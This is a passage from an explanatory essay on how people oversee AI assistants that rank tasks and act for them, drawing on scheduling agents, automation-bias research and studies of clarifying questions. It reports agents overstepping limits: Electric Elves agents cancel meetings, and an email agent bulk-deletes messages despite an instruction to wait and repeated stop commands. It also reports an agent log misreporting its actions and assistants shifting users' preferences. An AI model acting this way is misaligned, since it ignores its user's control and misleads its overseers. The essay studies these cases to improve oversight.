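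- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

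Friday had been choosing the most likely answer without considering how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose it is 95% sure that a meeting with the director is unnecessary. Cancelling correctly saves its user 10 minutes, and cancelling wrongly does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. The average result of cancelling is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 600 = −20.5 minutes, so Friday shouldn't cancel, even though it is very probably right. If asking the user takes 3 minutes and the user answers correctly, asking first saves an average of 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5 minutes.

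But the user may not answer, and the new version of Friday allowed for that. It planned a sequence of steps and compared the expected value of each sequence, including the cost of keeping other people waiting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' model gave these values:

| What Friday does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decides at once | 14.8 |
| Asks and waits indefinitely | −277 |
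| Asks, then decides if there is no answer | 41.9 |
| Asks, postpones the meeting, then decides if there is still no answer | 42.05 |

Requiring approval without a plan for an absent user was by far the worst choice, even though it prevents the agent from making mistakes. Postponing the meeting gave more time, with a small, known downside. But when the user was away from the department, postponing was no longer worthwhile: asking before deciding scored 31.4, compared with 28.0 when the delay was included.

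Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking. None of the four kinds of failure happened again. But the agents' predictions had started to change people's behavior, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), the team's later retrospective, draws lessons about privacy and office norms as well as autonomy.

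Users could also set limits that the calculation couldn't override. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or from acting without asking in certain situations. The planning program then ruled out every plan that had any chance of breaking a limit.

### The inbox that an agent deleted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages in bulk.

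Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident, along with screenshots of the conversation. The agent had sorted her email into what mattered and what didn't, and was acting on the messages it had ranked lowest. One of its commands was meant to throw away everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

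Yue says her real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agent programs replace the older parts of a long session with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait. That instruction had worked on a small test inbox, which never filled the model's input. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox look like evidence that the agent will behave well on a large one.

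The commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover much of her email. If the agent had sent 200 replies instead, she could not have taken them back. The agent could delete email from the start, and the only check on it was her instruction to wait, which was just a sentence in its input. By contrast, the assistants in PARE have no tools for changing anything until the user accepts a proposal, and Friday's planner excluded whatever its user had forbidden.

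## Why users stop checking the ranking

Summer Yue trusted an agent with her email after it had behaved well on a small test inbox. People trusted machines on similar evidence long before language models, and psychologists have terms for two ways this can go wrong. Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system that seems reliable, as when Ruth stops opening her inbox because six weeks of morning briefs have been fine. Automation bias is following an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when Ruth starts the client report because it tops the brief, without thinking about the play.

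### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both cases. Complacency therefore seems to require other tasks that compete for attention, and it is worse when the automation performs consistently.

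Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make omission errors when they miss something because the system didn't point it out, and commission errors when they do something wrong because the system recommended it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had only ordinary instruments, and others also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce certain events, the students who had it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for the students without it. Many students with the aid also followed it when it recommended a wrong action, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were fully reliable and the aid wasn't.

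Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Letting people experience automation failures during training can make them check more, but some still follow bad advice afterwards. A warning under Ruth's brief that the assistant can make mistakes would therefore probably change little.

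A morning brief meets both conditions for complacency. Ruth uses an assistant because she is busy, and she may well read the brief while making breakfast. If the assistant ranks most things sensibly every day, it is also consistent. But her task is easier than the volunteers' in other ways. She reads a short list once instead of watching gauges for half an hour at a time, and because the list is about her own life, she may notice that the play is missing.

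### One error a day

Suppose the brief ranks 20 items a day and puts each one in the wrong place 5% of the time. It makes 20 × 0.05 = 1 error a day on average. To check an item, Ruth has to open the message behind it and decide where it belongs, which takes about a minute. She checks two items a day at random, a tenth of the list. Over ten days, she finds about one of the ten errors.

She also learns little from her checks about how often the assistant is wrong. With a 5% error rate, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 items she checks in those ten days are in the right place, and she could easily conclude that the assistant never makes mistakes. She would need about 59 correct items in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, which would take a month at two a day. About 19 of every 20 checks find no mistake, so the habit is hard to keep.

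Random checks are probably better than what most people would do. Ruth is more likely to look closely at the top of the list, since she is about to act on it. She may notice a coupon that doesn't belong there, but she won't notice that her sister's message is 17th and should be third.

Items that the brief leaves out are worse, because Ruth can't check them unless she goes back to her inbox. If she receives ten emails a day that need a reply or a task, and her assistant ignores 4% of them, like the best language model in *Measure Before You Train*, it will leave out four emails every ten days. She wouldn't find any of them even if she checked all 20 items on each day's list perfectly.

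### A test with everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how well people supervise a language model that runs errands. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions, such as for failed attention checks. Each participant worked through six tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, turning each main step into one action.

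The participants belonged to four groups. One could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could approve each action, ask for a different one or choose one themselves. A third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone earned a 5p bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result, so they had a small incentive to pay attention.

Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

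| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
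| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, user involvement made no significant difference. It helped in the trip task, where the plan was good but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, but fewer than a quarter of the people who could step in got the right trip. Editing did harm when the plan was already good. In the alarm task, it significantly lowered the success rate because some people spoiled a perfect plan.

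After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated when people trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups had well-calibrated trust in about 50% of the plans. Someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would also have scored 50%, since three of the six were good.

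Participants were willing to make changes, but they weren't good at telling which plans and actions needed them. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once. The flawed plans were well organized and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who reported more experience with automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a result was correct.

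Taking part in both stages also made people feel they were working harder. The group that couldn't change anything was the most confident.

The study took each person roughly half an hour, so it can't show how checking declines over months. Its tasks also had right answers. A flawed currency plan fails for anyone, whereas a ranking that is wrong for Ruth may be right for another consultant with the same inbox. Still, if people miss errors they could find by comparing a plan with a two-sentence request, errors in a ranking should be harder to catch, because a user like Ruth has no written request to compare it with.

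### Small errors in long logs

More recent agents show their users a log of their actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. The participants ran three tasks at once, much as Ruth would do other things while her assistant worked. Excluding attempts that hit time limits or technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of the saving from an aquarium pass were wrong.

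The errors were small but changed the result. In the wrong pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a relevant part of the page, which is hard to spot in a log of its actions.

When participants in a later part of the research accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display were. Each study had only 12 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

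### Learning that an assistant is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers secretly told the language model advising them which answer to argue for, so that on the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence it had by then.

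When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, which was not a reliable difference. Four conversations with an assistant that argued for falsehoods hadn't made these participants more careful. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

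Ruth gets this kind of evidence for very few rankings. If the assistant leaves out the tax form, she will receive a fine, perhaps months later. If it puts a client's newsletter above a message from a friend, she may never find out that this was a mistake. Even if the friend writes less often, Ruth is unlikely to connect that to the ranking.

A plain list may influence Ruth less than a conversation would. Jones and colleagues found that a hint that just named an answer was much less persuasive than a chat with the model. But their participants had thought about every question and committed to an answer before they got any advice, while Ruth sees the assistant's ranking before she has formed her own.

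### How often people let agents act without review

The best data on long-term use comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from people changing a default they never liked. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

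The study also covers other uses of Anthropic's models. The company had Claude rate samples of agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. One group of actions, monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages, scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored about the same. These tasks are close to what a personal assistant does, and the low risk score seems right for an unnecessary alert. But the ratings, like Muse's audit trail, don't cover alerts that an agent should have sent but didn't.

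Approval may not mean that a user has checked what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because 97% of the requests may have been harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

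Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with nothing to lose may approve almost anything. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the older research on complacency and suggests that an approval gate protects people less the more often they see it. A daily list of 20 items would pass a total of 50 on the third day, although a night's sleep between briefs might restore some of Ruth's attention.

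Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, a far higher share than of its requests for permission. People may review a proposal more carefully when it arrives as a whole and they have their own view of what it should contain. A morning brief is more like a plan than like one in a long series of requests, so Ruth might object to it fairly often, though only to the items she can see.

### Do experienced users intervene when it matters?

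Anthropic reads the same data more favourably. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions than new users, but they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, usually less than a minute.) On this reading, people learn to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action.

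In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about a task's subject handed over more work with each instruction and succeeded more often. This is further evidence that people don't delegate mostly out of complacency, which should have made the experts do worse.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it may replace refusals. Experienced users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop an action that a new user could refuse in advance. The Decoder, a technology news site, also read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. According to the study, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody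 counted the errors that users should have stopped but didn't, so we can't tell from the data whether people intervened when it mattered.

The favourable reading also depends on the user seeing the work as it happens. A programmer can watch an agent edit the wrong file and stop it. Ruth's assistant ranks her tasks overnight and shows her only the result, so she has nothing to interrupt. The closest she could come is to notice that the brief seems too short for a Monday and check her inbox. An experienced user might well develop that instinct, but she would need to know roughly what her inbox contains, and she will know less about it the longer she relies on the brief.

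### How far pilots and programmers are a guide

No study appears to have measured complacency about personal task rankings directly. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, but its assistant didn't rank anything. A direct test could resemble the one with the dangerous command. For several months, consenting volunteers would receive briefs in which researchers had occasionally moved or removed an important item. The researchers would record what share of these changes people noticed and whether that share fell over time. The volunteers would have to rank their own obligations first, which may be why nobody has run such a test.

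Until then, the evidence comes from other fields, and each differs from Ruth's case in ways that matter.

| Field | What makes it a fair guide | What makes it a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Busy people monitor a system that is usually right | Instruments show the true state of the aircraft |
| Medicine | The software draws attention to some things and away from others | A later diagnosis often settles who was right |
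| Coding | Real users work with language model agents for months | Programs fail visibly, and tests catch many errors |

The medical comparison is closest when the assistant leaves something out. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues published a study of specialists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, these readers were less likely to find it than readers without the software. They missed it even with the whole image in front of them, whereas Ruth can't see her whole inbox when she reads her brief.

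In all three fields, a fact can prove the system wrong, but there is often no such fact for a ranking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes overreliance harder to measure. If Ruth accepts an order that puts the report first, an observer can't tell whether she agreed with it or didn't think about it, and she may not be sure herself.

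Studies of pilots, students and programmers have found that busy people check a consistent system less than they should, and the same very likely holds for people managing an inbox. But we can't tell from this research whether Ruth would miss 20% or 90% of her assistant's errors.

### When checking less makes sense

Ruth can also have good reasons to stop checking. In the example above, a check takes one minute and has a 5% chance of landing on an error. If she recognizes every error she looks at, checking is worth her time only when the average error wastes more than 1/0.05 = 20 minutes. If she recognizes only two in five, the threshold rises to 50 minutes. Most misplaced items waste far less time than that. She loses nothing, for example, when the assistant ranks a newsletter 12th instead of 15th.

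People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions, cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when checking became more worthwhile. Someone who checks a bank transfer but not the order of their newsletters is using their attention sensibly.

Checking can also make results worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Even if they reached the correct answer every time they overrode wrong advice, they were right in only 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% of cases, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. The people who spoiled a perfect alarm plan also changed something that was already right.

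This argument is weaker for rankings, because Ruth is the authority on her own priorities. If she moves the play above the report after thinking about it, she can't be wrong the way she could be about a fact. But if she reorders the list in a hurry, she can still make it worse, for instance by moving up a coupon because it expires tonight.

A bigger problem is that Ruth doesn't know how much harm errors do. Suppose 19 of every 20 errors waste 5 minutes, and the other, such as a missed tax deadline, does as much harm as losing 600 minutes. The average harm per error is (19 × 5 + 600)/20 = 34.75 minutes. If a one-minute check has a 5% chance of finding an error, it saves 0.05 × 34.75 = 1.7 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. But Ruth finds only about ten errors in 100 days, and there is a 60% chance that all of them are minor. Judging by those, a check saves her only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 minutes,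 less than the minute it takes, so she will reasonably stop checking.

Serious errors may do more harm once a user stops checking the ranking, because people who count on a reminder think less about what they have to do. She could still let the assistant order her newsletters and keep her own list of tasks that carry a fine if missed.

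## Asking, explaining and correcting

If Ruth kept her own list of tasks that carry a fine, it would protect her from some of the assistant's worst errors, but it wouldn't improve the ranking. The simplest way for the assistant to improve the ranking is to ask her.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant has put the client report and the school play in the wrong order, and a wrong order would waste 30 minutes. The expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. If a question takes Ruth one minute and prevents 80% of that loss, it saves 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 minutes, a net gain of 6.2 minutes. If a wrong order would waste only 4 minutes, the same question saves 0.8 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.96 minutes, slightly less than the minute it takes.

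Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give language models a general version of this rule:

net value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. In Ruth's first table, the report ranks first whenever urgency has a weight above 0.57, so asking whether her weight is 0.7 or 0.9 would waste her time.

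Dong and colleagues tried the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of the alternatives was to keep asking questions until the model's reported confidence was high enough, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on the model's own probability estimates, so an assistant that is confidently wrong about its user will not ask. If Ruth's assistant puts the chance of a wrong order at 1% when it is really 30%, it values the question at 0.8 × 0.01 × 30 = 0.24 minutes and does not ask it.

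Acting first is sometimes better than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* (2026) also considers that the user may correct the assistant afterwards. If Ruth could spot and fix a wrong order in 2 minutes, she would lose only 0.6 minutes on average, less than she would lose if the assistant asked. But she has to notice the mistake, and complacency makes that less likely.

### Too few questions, and often the wrong ones

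*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants know what to ask. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, owned by a fictional user named Jordan Avery. The assistant gets a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done and can question a language model that plays Jordan. Each request leaves out some details. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the assistant can find the restaurant in the log, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests.

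Only Jordan knew some of the details. The last two columns below show the share of these details that the assistant asked about, and the share of its requests that obtained a new one.

| Model | Tasks fully correct | Score on details in the log | Score on details only Jordan knew | Needed details requested | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
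| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 53.8% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |

By default, all seven models in the study asked too few questions. Sometimes a model identified a missing detail but guessed it instead of asking. At other times it failed to detect the gap, as when an assistant booking a round trip accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

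Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to look for gaps before starting helped a lot. Based on the percentages, it obtained about 67 more of the details it needed, but it also made about 111 more unnecessary requests. The extra questions could still be worthwhile if a wrong booking does much more harm than a needless question.

As Qwen3.8-27B was given more of Jordan's history, it got better at inferring habits, but the share of needed details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. An assistant with two years of Ruth's email might similarly be less likely to ask her what matters this morning, even though the email may not show it.

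The answers to some questions become useful only later. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants ask about lasting preferences before needing to know them. They gave 20 invented people a total of 284 hidden rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The assistant first helped each person with everyday tasks and could ask any questions. The person then went offline, and the assistant had to make decisions that depended on the rules, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

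Eight models made the right decision in 15.0% to 23.7% of cases by default, and in 82.5% to 96.7% when Wu and colleagues gave them the relevant rule. The default scores are low partly because the researchers chose rules that a sensible assistant wouldn't guess. But encouraging the models to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of the gap, and six of the eight still asked almost none.

The researchers then told the models to ask one question about a lasting preference in every session. Seven of them complied, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions uncovered a hidden rule. If about one question in twelve uncovers a rule and each question takes a minute, Ruth would spend about 12 minutes passing on each rule. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the test counts a question as a miss unless it matches one of about 14 rules per person, and a real person has many more preferences. The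 study also used models older than the strongest ones now available.

Both tests suggest that assistants ask too little by default and waste many of their questions when pushed to ask more. Neither test involves ranking obligations, and both use simulated users, which never stop answering out of annoyance.

### Making fewer questions count

Limiting the number of questions an assistant asks can save the user effort without losing much. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) scored each question by the attention it demands: one unit for the interruption, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it is unnecessary. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference in effort agreed with the score 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

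In simulated customer service, limiting eight models to one to three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Having the model check each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13%. Zhang and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule, which demanded slightly more attention than letting models ask freely and lowered the task score by two points. The theory of when to ask is therefore sounder than the estimates models currently use to apply it.

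Ruth may also have preferences about being asked. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can learn such preferences from a user's reactions. Their four simulated users, based on television characters, each had 14 preferences, such as how much an assistant should do alone, with separate settings for work and personal life. After 99 sessions, assistants that searched a memory for relevant entries chose the right setting about 50% of the time, no more often than assistants without memory. Assistants that read a plain memory file in full chose correctly 59.2% of the time.

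Assistants with the file were also worse at keeping work and home preferences separate. When the correct settings for work and home differed, they got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants without memory. If Ruth told an assistant with the file to stop asking before it moved client calls, it might stop asking about school meetings too. When assistants were told the correct setting directly, they chose it at least 96% of the time, which is a strong argument for letting people write such preferences down.

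### Preferences the user can read and edit

Written preferences are most useful when a program has to follow them. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes MeetMate, where a language model translates what people say into rules and a constraint solver then finds the meeting time that best satisfies them.

The research began with a diary study, in which 64 employees of a technology company recorded how they scheduled 114 meetings. Participants gave 211 reasons for wanting a different time from the one their calendar program suggested. About half concerned the day or hour, and others concerned who had to attend or when a child needed collecting. Their calendars rarely contained this information. For example, a block marked "busy" might be a real meeting or time a colleague had set aside to work.

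In MeetMate, each preference becomes a short program, f, that returns 1 if a possible time satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. The solver gives each time t a score:

score(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

The weights, w, come from an ordered list, and each is larger than the sum of those below it. Suppose Ruth's rules for a client call are to avoid the school play, fit the client's office hours and leave her morning free, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. A time that satisfies only the first rule scores 4, so it ranks above a time that satisfies only the other two, which scores 3.

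The solver checks every possible time, so no other time can score higher than its choice under the rules it has. An ordinary language model's choice comes with no such guarantee. But the solver can't check whether the rules are complete, whether the model translated them correctly, or whether Ruth would endorse their order. For example, if the play is listed only on a paper flyer, the highest-scoring time may fall during the play.

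Lawless and colleagues tested the translation step against programs written by software developers. With GPT-4, 97.2% of the generated programs ran, and 95.8% of the meeting times they accepted satisfied the preference. GPT-4 was worse at recognizing whether MeetMate had the information to apply a preference, with 79.8% accuracy. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Ten people then used MeetMate to schedule meetings at a fictional company. They liked being able to write naturally, and could change priorities by typing, for example, that a colleague had to attend. But the model made 14 errors, including turning "after 11am" into before 11. Participants couldn't see the list of rules or the programs, so they couldn't find out what had gone wrong. When a similar reversal spoiled a request for a meeting within 24 hours, one participant attributed the result to a different cause.

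Hiding the list also hides how the model ranks the rules on it. In one example, the model put a rule first when it was worded with "need" but fourth when it was worded with "if possible". A polite user could get less of what she wants without knowing why. If she could see the list, she could move the rule herself. PEARL's store of plain-language strategies could serve the same purpose if users could edit it.

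A strict order of rules also has a drawback, because no number of lower rules can outweigh a higher one. If Ruth put "family comes first" at the top, even her cousin's holiday photos would rank above the client report, so she would need a narrower rule, such as "school events and family illness come first".

### Showing reasons and omissions

MeetMate explains each suggested time in a sentence, for example that it is before 11 on Tuesday but one colleague can't attend. A language model writes the sentence from the solver's record of which rules the time satisfies, so the explanation describes how the program actually chose, unlike many of the explanations in Freedman and Toni's experiments. But three of the ten participants in MeetMate's study didn't read the explanations, and others wanted to know why the program couldn't offer the day they had asked for.

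Seven participants preferred to see several suggestions, which helped them work out what they wanted. One had insisted throughout on taking the first available time, then refused a 5 p.m. meeting because the working day had started at 7. An assistant could similarly offer Ruth two plans for her morning, one in which she finishes the report and one in which she finishes the costume, and tell her what each would delay. Participants were asked what they thought of such choices, but the study didn't measure whether having them led to better decisions.

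Explaining why each item is in a brief doesn't help the user find important messages that were left out. One proposal is to show a random sample of the omitted messages. Suppose Ruth's assistant omits 40 messages a day, and on average 0.4 of them need her attention. Showing her three at random would reveal 0.4 × 3/40 = 0.03 such messages a day, or about one a month. Another proposal, which would probably work better, is to list the senders of all the omitted messages. Ruth can scan 40 names in well under a minute and would notice her sister's, but the list wouldn't help her spot an important message from a stranger.

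### Limiting delegation and comparing rankings

Ruth could also let the assistant decide without asking only where mistakes do little harm. The value of asking can help her draw the line. If a question takes one minute and prevents 80% of the loss, the assistant should ask about a choice that could waste 5 minutes only when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. It should ask about a choice that could do as much harm as losing 600 minutes when the chance is above about 0.2%. Models are unlikely to estimate such small chances reliably, so it is safer for Ruth to name the categories herself. She could let the assistant rank newsletters, but not decline a family invitation or drop anything with a legal deadline.

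Users of Electric Elves set limits on what their agents could do with meetings, and the agents' planner kept within them. Xuan and colleagues found that people who compared assistants' responses to everyday situations preferred responses that kept the user in control, for example by asking before acting. Limits like those in Electric Elves are harder to apply to a ranking, because an assistant can put a tax form at the bottom of the list without taking any action that a limit would block.

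Ruth could also rank a few obligations herself once a month, before she sees the assistant's order. Five obligations make ten pairs. If she and the assistant order two of those pairs differently, she can look at those two and decide whether the assistant misunderstood her, a fact was missing, or she prefers the assistant's order. She should include something the assistant left out, or the comparison will test only what the assistant already noticed. One morning's ranking may reflect her mood, so she shouldn't change a rule until the same disagreement has appeared several times.

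### Does this give the work back?

One objection is that people use an assistant to avoid this work. Participants in the MeetMate study complained about the back-and-forth, and one had to rewrite the same preference four times. The times below are rough guesses for Ruth.

| Safeguard | Time it takes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions a day | 3 minutes a day | Tests with simulated users |
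| Reasons and alternatives | 1 minute a day | Ten people's opinions on scheduling |
| Names of senders left out | 1 minute a day | Proposal |
| Rules she can edit | 20 minutes once, then occasional changes | Scheduling by chat, with the list hidden |
| Limits by stakes | 10 minutes once | Use with meetings; a proposal for rankings |
| Comparing rankings | 5 minutes a month | Proposal |

The regular safeguards take about 155 minutes in a 30-day month. If the assistant saves Ruth 20 minutes a day, or 600 a month, she keeps about three-quarters of that time. If it saves her 5 minutes a day, or 150 a month, she would do better without it.

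She doesn't need all of them. Limits and written rules take little time after the first day, and they protect her even when she is too busy to check. Questions are worth her time only when the assistant asks the right ones, so a cap of one a day might suit her better than three. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when several tasks need one person's attention, an assistant that looks something up itself leaves the person free to help with the others. The assistant can also continue with other work while it waits for an answer.

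The objection is correct that users will always have to do some of the work themselves. Ruth can delegate reading 60 emails entirely, but she has to decide whether a client matters more than a school play, unless she is willing to accept someone else's answer.

### When suggestions change the preference

After a year of morning briefs, Ruth's judgement may not be independent of the assistant's, and every safeguard that relies on her judgement assumes that it is. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a spiral in which people's interests partly determine what they choose to see, and what they see then changes those interests. Repeatedly choosing the same thing may therefore reflect earlier exposure as well as an existing preference.

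Suppose Ruth puts a weight of 0.5 on urgency, which ranks the play first, and her assistant uses 0.7, which ranks the report first. If using the assistant moves her weight a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.7 each month, it will reach 0.58 in the fifth month, and she will start to rank the report first herself. Her monthly comparison would then show more agreement between them, as if the assistant had learned her preferences, although only her weight had changed.

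Nobody knows whether briefs have an effect this large, or any effect. The closest experimental evidence concerns a different choice, whether to talk to an AI or a human. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI for the next conversation. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

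Other evidence suggests that stated preferences can be stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) re-surveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025 the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. However, people may readily agree with their own words, and preferences about how an assistant should behave are different from preferences about which task to do first.

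The risk is greater if training rewards an assistant for agreement. Such an assistant could score well either by learning what Ruth wants or by making her easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward both. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

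*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how much an assistant can influence a person's preferences. A developer would estimate how far those preferences had moved from where they would have been under a baseline system, then cap both the monthly change and the total. The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the person would have preferred without the assistant.

She can approximate it by ranking some typical obligations before she starts using the assistant and recording her reasons and the date. A year later, she could rank them again without looking at the old list, then compare the two. If the play has fallen below the report, she may have a good reason, such as her son no longer minding whether she comes. If she can't find one, she can restore the old order and tell the assistant to use it.
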